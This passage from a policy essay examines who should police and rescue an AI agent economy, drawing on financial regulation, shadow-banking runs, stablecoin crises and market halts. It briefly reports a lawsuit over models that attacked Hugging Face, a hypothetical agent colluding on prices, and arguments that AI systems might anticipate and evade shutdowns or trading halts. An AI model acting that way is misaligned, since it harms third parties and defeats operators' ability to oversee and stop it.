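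Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor over a bad report. Gyges also points to social ties between METR's staff and AI companies that might disqualify a financial auditor. Despite depending on Anthropic's consent, METR raised concern in a recent report about how close the top companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, according to NPR. The report examined how Anthropic used AI to speed up model development. The nonprofit may also be able to survive losing its access, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

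These arrangements again concern training, alignment and monitoring inside the AI companies. No evaluator is responsible for checking whether an operator suspends agents that break a marketplace's rules.

### Rules with legal force

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation of possible violations of American consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could be costly and force it to change its models.

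The FTC's authority covers unfair or deceptive business practices. If a marketplace advertised that it verified every agent's owner and then didn't, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive. It would have a harder case against a marketplace that had promised nothing, so operators have some reason to make vague promises. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence under this general rule. It has to obtain an order first and can then seek penalties if the company violates that order.

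The European Union has three laws that apply more directly to operators. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties concern models, as the White House accord does.

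The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces where consumers buy from businesses to collect each seller's name, address, identification and payment details before the seller can trade, although small marketplaces are exempt. An online platform that suspends a user must give reasons and offer a free way to complain, and it can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. An agent marketplace open to consumers would probably have to follow these rules. The identity check would not apply if only businesses bought there.

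The Digital Markets Act applies to a few very large platforms, which the European Commission designates. The companies that run them may not rank their own products more favourably than those of other businesses on the platform, or use private data about those businesses to compete with them.

| Measure | Does it cover transactions between agents? |
|---|---|
| White House accord | No |
| Embedded evaluators | No |
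| FTC inquiries | Only if a company deceived or unfairly harmed consumers |
| EU AI Act | Only through the general risks of a powerful model |
| EU Digital Services Act | Partly, mainly where consumers buy from businesses |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Only on designated platforms, and mainly to protect competition |

The two laws that come closest to governing an agent market were written for people who shop and sell online. Neither law requires an operator to control exit points or watch for a crash.

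### Who pays for the damage

Lawsuits could give operators a reason to enforce boundaries where specific rules don't. OpenAI faces a class action in California after its models attacked Hugging Face. According to Duball, the plaintiffs argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying the models acted autonomously. If courts agree, AI companies will be liable for more of the damage their agents do. In its prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and says it is unclear which laws apply.

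Several companies may share responsibility for one agent. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. The company that used the agent might face an antitrust investigation and then a dispute with its AI vendor over who should have prevented the deal. Each company may expect the other to pay and so take too little care. The marketplace's operator could read all the messages, so it might have been best placed to notice the agreement, but it may not be involved in either the investigation or the dispute.

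New European product liability rules, which cover products sold after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. An injured person won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that a defect caused the harm. The rules cover injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses, so they would not compensate the furniture maker if its agent paid £4,000 for a £400 delivery.

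### Policing a market you trade in

An operator strong enough to contain agents can also abuse its position. Suppose the operator of the furniture maker's marketplace launches its own delivery service, then suspends the haulier's agent for "suspicious behaviour". The haulier's customers switch to the operator's service. The suspension may be justified, but only the operator has seen the evidence.

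Amazon already runs a market in which it sells its own goods. The European Commission investigated whether Amazon used independent sellers' private data to decide which products to sell, and in 2022 Amazon promised to stop. An agent marketplace would hold far more revealing data, including full records of negotiations.

Safety rules can also exclude rivals that have done nothing wrong. A $5 million audit takes 0.1% of a company's revenue if it earns $5 billion, but a quarter if it earns $20 million. Chen (2026), in *White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears*, similarly writes that large AI companies can absorb compliance costs that smaller competitors can't. Chen also reports that 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for safety rules that don't shield the leading companies from competition.

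American courts have limited private enforcers in finance. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct wires to a nonmember broker in Dallas, without giving the broker reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the exchange had broken antitrust law and that its power to regulate members did not excuse this.

Brokers can appeal a FINRA penalty within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2024 an appeals court temporarily blocked FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Merchants have much weaker rights. When a bank closes an account for certain violations, it adds the merchant to a Mastercard list that other banks check, and the entry stays there for five years. A merchant who thinks the entry is a mistake usually has to persuade the bank that made it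 to remove it.

A hearing before every suspension would slow the operator down, and speed is its main advantage. Suspending an agent at every alarm would be worse, because the very accurate detector in the earlier example flagged about 50 legitimate transactions for every illicit one. An operator could instead hold a suspicious payment for a day and let an independent reviewer decide on anything longer, so an honest haulier would lose at most a day's business. The reviewer would need to see the operator's evidence, including any that named other customers.

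### Legal duties and public audits

A law could require operators to control exits and leave the daily work to them, while public auditors check the results. This would combine the operator's information and speed with the regulator's legal force. In the example of the two marketplaces, laxness was worth $15 million a year. If an audit caught a lax operator 20% of the time, the fine would have to exceed $75 million to make laxness unprofitable.

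Suppose each marketplace has a turnover of $2 billion. A maximum fine of 3%, as in the AI Act, would be $60 million, so audits would have to catch more than 25% of lax operators. The 6% maximum in the Digital Services Act would lower that threshold to 12.5%. Both thresholds assume the maximum fine, which regulators rarely impose.

It also matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, tested a system in which the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings checked again. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied,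 and the factories reduced their pollution. Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. A government could adopt the system tested in Gujarat without changing what the auditors examine, though far fewer people are qualified to audit an AI company than to measure factory pollution.

Public audits would also protect against failures that share a cause. Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence for agent markets: market design, the safety of individual agents, monitoring, and regulation. They expect the layers to work well together if their failures are largely unrelated. If each layer independently misses 10% of dangerous events, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. But suppose one operator controls the first three layers, the regulator relies on its reports, and the operator overlooks violations by its best customers, who cause 5% of dangerous events.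 About 5% of dangerous events would then get through, 500 times as many. Auditors should therefore start with the accounts that earn the operator the most.

Another design would copy FINRA and require every marketplace to join one industry body overseen by a public agency. Marketplaces could no longer gain customers by choosing a laxer domestic rulebook, and the body could hire specialists more easily than a government could. The NASD's history suggests that the body should be separate from any marketplace and have outsiders on its board. The body would have little power over marketplaces abroad.

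Lawmakers could also make operators fully liable for harm to outsiders. An operator would then weigh the $100,000 of expected damage against the $10,000 in fees and suspend the agent without waiting for an instruction. Liability works only for damage the operator can afford. A company worth $500 million can't lose more than $500 million, so if its agents caused a $10 billion crash, it would bear at most 5% of the cost. Compulsory insurance would cover more of the damage, but only up to the limit of the policy.

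## Who would rescue an agent economy, and would rescue redraw its boundary?

If agents caused more damage than their operator could pay for, the victims would bear the rest unless somebody else paid. In finance, governments have repeatedly rescued firms they had never promised to protect. Shadow banks operated outside the rules for banks, but by the end of 2008 many of them had public support.

### Why shadow banks were fragile

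Banks take deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and make loans that borrowers repay over years. Even a sound bank can't pay if all its depositors want cash on the same day. Governments therefore insure deposits, and central banks lend to banks in emergencies. *Shadow Banking* (Pozsar, Adrian and colleagues, 2010) describes how firms outside banking came to do the same work without either protection.

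These firms worked in a chain. A finance company made the loans, another company held them, and a securities dealer pooled them and turned them into bonds. Other firms bought the bonds with borrowed money, much of it from money market funds. A chain could have seven or more steps and was usually longer when the loans were riskier. Investors at one end could ask for their money back the next day, even though the families at the other end had decades to repay their mortgages.

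Private companies provided guarantees like those the government gave to banks. Some promised to lend if investors stopped lending, and others promised to cover losses. They charged too little, because almost everyone underestimated how far the prices of different assets would fall together in a crisis. When investors began to doubt the guarantors in 2007, they withdrew their money, sometimes even when the guarantor was sound. The run ended only after public guarantees and loans completely replaced the private ones.

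Shadow banks owed nearly $22 trillion in June 2007, and banks owed about $14 trillion, by the researchers' gross measure, which counts some money more than once as it passes along the chain. Banks also held many of the bonds and had promised emergency credit to the firms in the chain, so a government that let those firms fail would have put the banks at risk too.

### The rescue of 2008

On 16 September 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, a money market fund called the Reserve Primary Fund announced that its shares were no longer worth the usual $1. Investors then pulled $439 billion from money market funds, according to the New Bagehot Project's *Account Guarantee Programs*. That was more than the whole stablecoin market was worth in April 2026.

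Investors had good reason to hurry. If a fund has lost a fraction *l* of its assets, and a fraction *r* of its investors have already withdrawn at $1 a share, each remaining share is worth, in dollars,

1 − *l* ÷ (1 − *r*)

If investors can still withdraw a full dollar per share after a loss, those who remain bear all of it. If the loss is 1%, a remaining share is worth 99 cents when nobody has withdrawn, 98 cents when half the investors have, and 90 cents when 90% have.

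On 19 September, the Treasury guaranteed investors' holdings in the funds that joined its scheme. The guarantee covered only balances that investors already held, so people couldn't get it by moving their bank deposits into the funds. The same day, the Federal Reserve announced emergency loans for buyers of the funds' assets, as the New Bagehot Project's *Market Support Programs* describes.

The Federal Reserve used a 1932 law that lets it lend beyond banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Weinberg, in *Federal Reserve Credit Programs During the Meltdown*, gives the largest amount outstanding under each programme. These four did most to support shadow banking:

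| Programme | Announced in 2008 | Who it helped | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term Securities Lending Facility | 11 March | Securities dealers | $236 billion |
| Primary Dealer Credit Facility | 16 March | Securities dealers | $130 billion |
| Money market fund liquidity facility | 19 September | Money market funds, through banks | $152 billion |
| Commercial Paper Funding Facility | 7 October | Companies that issued short-term debt | $350 billion |

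Borrowers repaid all these loans with interest. The larger cost may have been what investors learned to expect.

### The repeat in 2020

The SEC tried to make another rescue unnecessary. In 2010 it required most money market funds to keep at least 10% of their assets in a form they could turn into cash within a day, and 30% within a week. In 2014 it let funds charge for withdrawals, or stop them for up to ten business days (a "gate"), if the share they could turn into cash within a week fell below 30%.

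When the pandemic frightened investors in March 2020, they again rushed to withdraw money from prime funds, which lend mostly to companies and banks. Prime funds for institutional investors lost 30% of their assets in two weeks, compared with 26% in the worst two weeks of September 2008, according to a government report reprinted in the Federal Register (2021). The dollar amount was smaller, about $100 billion compared with $350 billion, because the funds had shrunk.

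The gates may have made the run worse. Withdrawals sped up as funds approached the 30% limit, which suggests that investors wanted to get out before a gate closed, although no fund imposed one. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023) reports that the SEC abolished the gates in 2023, accepting that they "may not be an effective tool" against heavy withdrawals.

The Federal Reserve announced another lending programme for the funds on 18 March. Its lending peaked at just over $50 billion, about 5% of the assets of the funds it covered, but withdrawals soon slowed. They also slowed at European dollar funds that weren't eligible for the loans, although other Federal Reserve programmes probably helped too.

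After 2008, Congress barred the Treasury from using the same pot of money to guarantee the funds again. It temporarily lifted the ban in 2020, although the Treasury never used the power. A promise not to rescue anyone is easy to make in a calm year, but investors had now seen Congress suspend one in a crisis.

### How an expected rescue helps the outside grow

Suppose a shadow bank has a 2% chance of failing each year, and its lenders would lose 40% of their money if it did. They would want an extra 0.8% in interest to cover the risk. If they thought the government would rescue the firm three times out of four, they would accept 0.2%. On $10 billion of borrowing, the firm would save $60 million a year without paying for insurance or following the rules that banks accept in exchange for protection.

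Economists use the term moral hazard for people's tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. It worsens Goodhart's boundary problem, because a rescue makes the unregulated side cheaper as well as safer. The government report warned that two rescues in 12 years could convince investors that a third would follow.

Prime funds' assets doubled from $550 billion at the end of 2016 to $1.1 trillion in February 2020. Investors may have been counting on a rescue, but the funds also paid more interest than those that held government debt, which could also explain the growth.

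The effect on agents' trade might be smaller. In the earlier example, trading outside a sandbox cost users 1% of the value they traded. If they expected the government to cover half of that, their gain from leaving would rise from 3% to 3.5%. With a switching cost of $30, they would break even after trading about $857 instead of $1,000. An expected rescue would matter more to anyone who lent money to the outside marketplace.

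### A stablecoin's weekend in 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on Friday, 10 March 2023, after customers withdrew over $40 billion in a day. That evening Circle announced that $3.3 billion of the reserves behind its stablecoin, USDC, were stuck at the bank. Circle largely stopped redeeming tokens over the weekend, and USDC fell to 86 cents. *In the Shadow of Bank Runs* (Du, Sonawane and Watsky, 2025) follows these events hour by hour.

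The stuck money was about 8% of the reserves, so if Circle had lost all of it, the rest would have covered 92 cents per token. But if half the holders had first redeemed at $1, the others would have had only 84 cents per token, according to the formula for money market funds. Some sellers may also have needed their money before Monday.

A bank can stop withdrawals by closing its doors, but the run on Circle continued after redemptions closed because holders could still sell their tokens to one another. Trading reached nearly $2 billion an hour.

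The run also spread through software. MakerDAO, which issues another stablecoin called Dai, had a program that exchanged Dai for USDC at one to one, which was meant to keep Dai at a dollar. When USDC fell, traders used the program to swap it for Dai, about a billion tokens on each of two days, and Dai's price fell too. MakerDAO's members approved tighter limits in just over two hours, but their rules imposed a 48-hour delay. The limits took effect on Monday, when the worst was over.

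A public guarantee for Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, rather than for USDC holders, ended the run. On Sunday evening the American authorities promised to protect every depositor at the bank, including Circle. USDC recovered sharply and was back at a dollar once Circle resumed redemptions on Monday.

Circle may have been close to a private rescue. Roberts (2023) reports in *Coinbase offered $3B backstop to Circle in bid to stabilize USDC* that the exchange Coinbase had offered Circle a credit line and that the companies were about to announce it. The account comes from one unnamed person, though Circle did not deny it. Such a loan might have worked for a single issuer with good assets, but private guarantors failed in 2008 because everyone needed them at once.

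The GENIUS Act gives token holders first claim on the reserves if an issuer fails. If the reserves fall short, holders also rank ahead of other creditors for what they are still owed. A bankruptcy court must try to order the first payments within 14 days of a hearing. But the Act provides no deposit insurance, and it bars issuers from marketing their tokens as government-backed. In the European Union, issuers must plan how they would redeem their tokens in a crisis, but deposit insurance doesn't cover the tokens there either.

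Holders could therefore be unable to pay anyone for weeks, even if they eventually recovered all their money. An agent that buys computing power by the minute might stop running long before the court ruled.

### What could suffer a run?

The history of shadow banking is most useful where someone can demand money at once from a firm that has tied it up. Only parts of an agent economy would work this way.

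| What people or agents rely on | Can they demand cash at once? | What a panic would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoins | Yes, from the issuer or by selling | A run |
| Marketplace credits redeemable for dollars | Yes | A run, if the operator has invested the dollars |
| Prepaid computing time | Usually not | A rush to use it |
| Short loans between agents | When each loan ends | Lenders refuse to renew |
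| Agents' everyday work | No | An interruption, not a run |

If a provider has sold 9,000 chip-hours in advance and can deliver 1,000 a day, customers who fear it will fail may all try to use their hours immediately, and the last ones will wait nine days. This is a queue rather than a bank run, because the provider owes them computing time, which its chips can supply. It becomes more like a bank run if customers can demand refunds after the provider has spent their money on chips.

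Loans between agents could be more fragile. Suppose the furniture maker's agent buys wood today and its customers pay in a month. If it borrows the money for an hour at a time, its lenders must renew the loan more than 700 times, and they might stop after a single bad rumour. A one-month loan would cost more but would not need renewing, so a sandbox operator could set a minimum length for loans.

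The lesson of shadow banking does not carry over to a haulage company whose route-planning agent stops working. Unlike a bank's customers, the company has no deposit to withdraw. An emergency loan might help it pay its drivers but wouldn't restore its route planning. The failure is more like a power cut, and the remedy is a second supplier or staff who can still plan routes by hand.

### Crises at the speed of software

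Danielsson and Uthemann use a mathematical model to ask how AI would change a run. Investors in the model decide whether to stay or leave, and a crisis happens if too many leave. People sometimes fail to get out in time, but AI investors always succeed. The system's strength is the share of investors whose departure it can survive, and a run occurs if that strength is below

(*c* ÷ *b*) × [(1 − μ)*p* + μ]

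Here *c* is the cost of staying, *b* is what staying pays if there is no crisis, μ is the share of investors that are AI, and *p* is a person's chance of getting out.

If *c* is half of *b* and *p* is 60%, the threshold is 30% when all investors are human and 40% when half are AI. A system that could survive losing 35% of its investors would be safe in the first case but suffer a run in the second, even with the same assets. The assumption that AI investors always get out is generous, since they can't all sell first.

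The economists expect AI to cut the length of a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. They propose that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically once prices fall by a set amount. AI investors who knew this would have no reason to bet on a larger fall. Danielsson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, adds that an AI which expects no timely help is more likely to pull money out.

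This conflicts with the lesson of 2008 and 2020. A promise of quick help calms a panic, but it also makes risky borrowing cheaper in the years before one. Daníelsson (2025) accepts in *AI and financial stability* that firms could game a badly designed promise. Charging for the protection in advance, as deposit insurers charge banks, would reduce that subsidy to risky borrowing.

### Stopping the market

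An operator could halt trading while people work out what has gone wrong. For most of the trading day, American stock exchanges pause for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7%. They close until the next day if it falls 20%. They paused four times in March 2020.

A known limit can also cause a rush to exit. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The markets closed early twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule. Many traders had apparently sold early to avoid getting trapped, as investors in American money market funds did four years later. Agents could calculate the distance to a limit continuously and leave sooner.

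Daníelsson objects to relying on an off switch for AI systems. Other systems may depend on them, so a shutdown could cause more disruption than the original fault. AI systems at different companies may also be interacting, and some may anticipate the shutdown and adapt to it. He and Uthemann think AI could get around a halt by trading in several markets at once. Neither source tests these arguments, which are about future systems.

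The objections are weaker against a narrow halt. An operator could freeze large payments out of the marketplace while agents continued to book deliveries and answer customers. But some owners would need that money to pay debts elsewhere. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, a lender who asks for more collateral wants cash immediately, however sound the borrower's investments are. An owner whose credits were frozen might have to sell other assets in a falling market.

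### Turning back the clock

The operator of a closed market can restore every balance to an earlier state, which no central bank can do. Suppose a faulty agent pays 10,000 credits to a stranger. If the stranger still has the credits, the operator can return them. If the stranger has already spent 4,000 on a translation and exchanged 6,000 for dollars at a bank, the operator can still rewrite its own ledger, but that won't undo the translator's work or recover the dollars.

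The best-known reversal on a blockchain worked because the stolen money could not be spent right away. In June 2016, an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, the currency of Ethereum, from an investment fund called The DAO. The fund's code kept the attacker from spending it for several weeks, and in that time most of Ethereum's users adopted new software that returned the ether to investors. A minority refused and kept using the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, so the rescue split one currency into two.

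A delay on payments out of a sandbox would give its operator the same chance. With a one-day delay, the operator could undo any theft it discovered within a day, but every honest user would have to wait too. Agents trading inside the sandbox could still settle instantly.

Operators can also issue new credits to replace lost ones, but they can't create dollars. If an operator holds $100 million against 100 million credits and issues another 20 million to victims of a fault, the reserves cover only 83 cents per credit. Holders who notice will want to redeem before others do, so the compensation could start a run. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, can't undo yesterday's payments between banks, but it can create as many dollars as it needs to lend.

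### Public support for AI companies

The companies behind the agents might need rescuing too. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to borrow for chips. After criticism, she said OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. But in October, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres.

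Altman had also suggested in an interview that the government would become AI's insurer of last resort. He later explained that he meant for catastrophes, such as a large AI cyberattack, not for a company's debts. In an agent economy the two could be hard to separate, because paying for the damage from a crash might bankrupt the operator responsible.

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the United States had at least five leading developers, so if one failed, others would take its place. This is a good argument against rescuing a single company's shareholders. It is weaker if customers can't switch quickly, and DoorDash thought replacing one model might take six months. Several developers could also fail together if they had all borrowed heavily on the same expectation of growth.

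In Danielsson's 2026 analysis of the AI boom, the damage from a bust depends on who financed the boom. If shareholders lose their investment, the technology can still be useful and the rest of the economy may hardly suffer. But if banks lent the money, their losses could reduce lending and disrupt payments, especially when supervisors can't see how much the banks are owed. Governments would then have to decide, as in 2008, whether to mount a rescue, even if none of them had promised AI companies anything.

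Governments could protect a service without protecting its owners. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, depositors got all their money while shareholders got no protection. A government could similarly lend a failed operator enough to keep its agents running for a few months, until customers had moved or a buyer had taken over. The operator would need to have kept its records and software in a form that someone else could use.

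### Where a rescue would put the boundary

Any rescue has to define who qualifies, and that definition becomes a new perimeter. In 2008, the Treasury set eligibility by date. In an agent economy, a government might compensate only owners with verified identities who had traded inside an approved sandbox. That would give users another reason to join the sandbox, and those outside would know that they traded at their own risk.

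But the exclusion would be hard to maintain if outsiders owed money to insiders. Suppose an unapproved marketplace collapses owing $2 billion to companies inside the sandbox. If those companies can't pay their own suppliers, the government may have to rescue the marketplace to protect the people it had agreed to cover. Regulators could prevent this by limiting how much banks and sandbox members may lend to outside marketplaces, but the limit has to be in place before the loans are made.

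A government that rescues outsiders will probably want to supervise them afterwards. The SEC tightened its rules for money market funds after both rescues, but the funds' investors kept some of the benefit of expected support. New rules would have to cost outsiders at least as much as that support was worth, or the next group of firms would have good reason to set up just outside the rules' reach.
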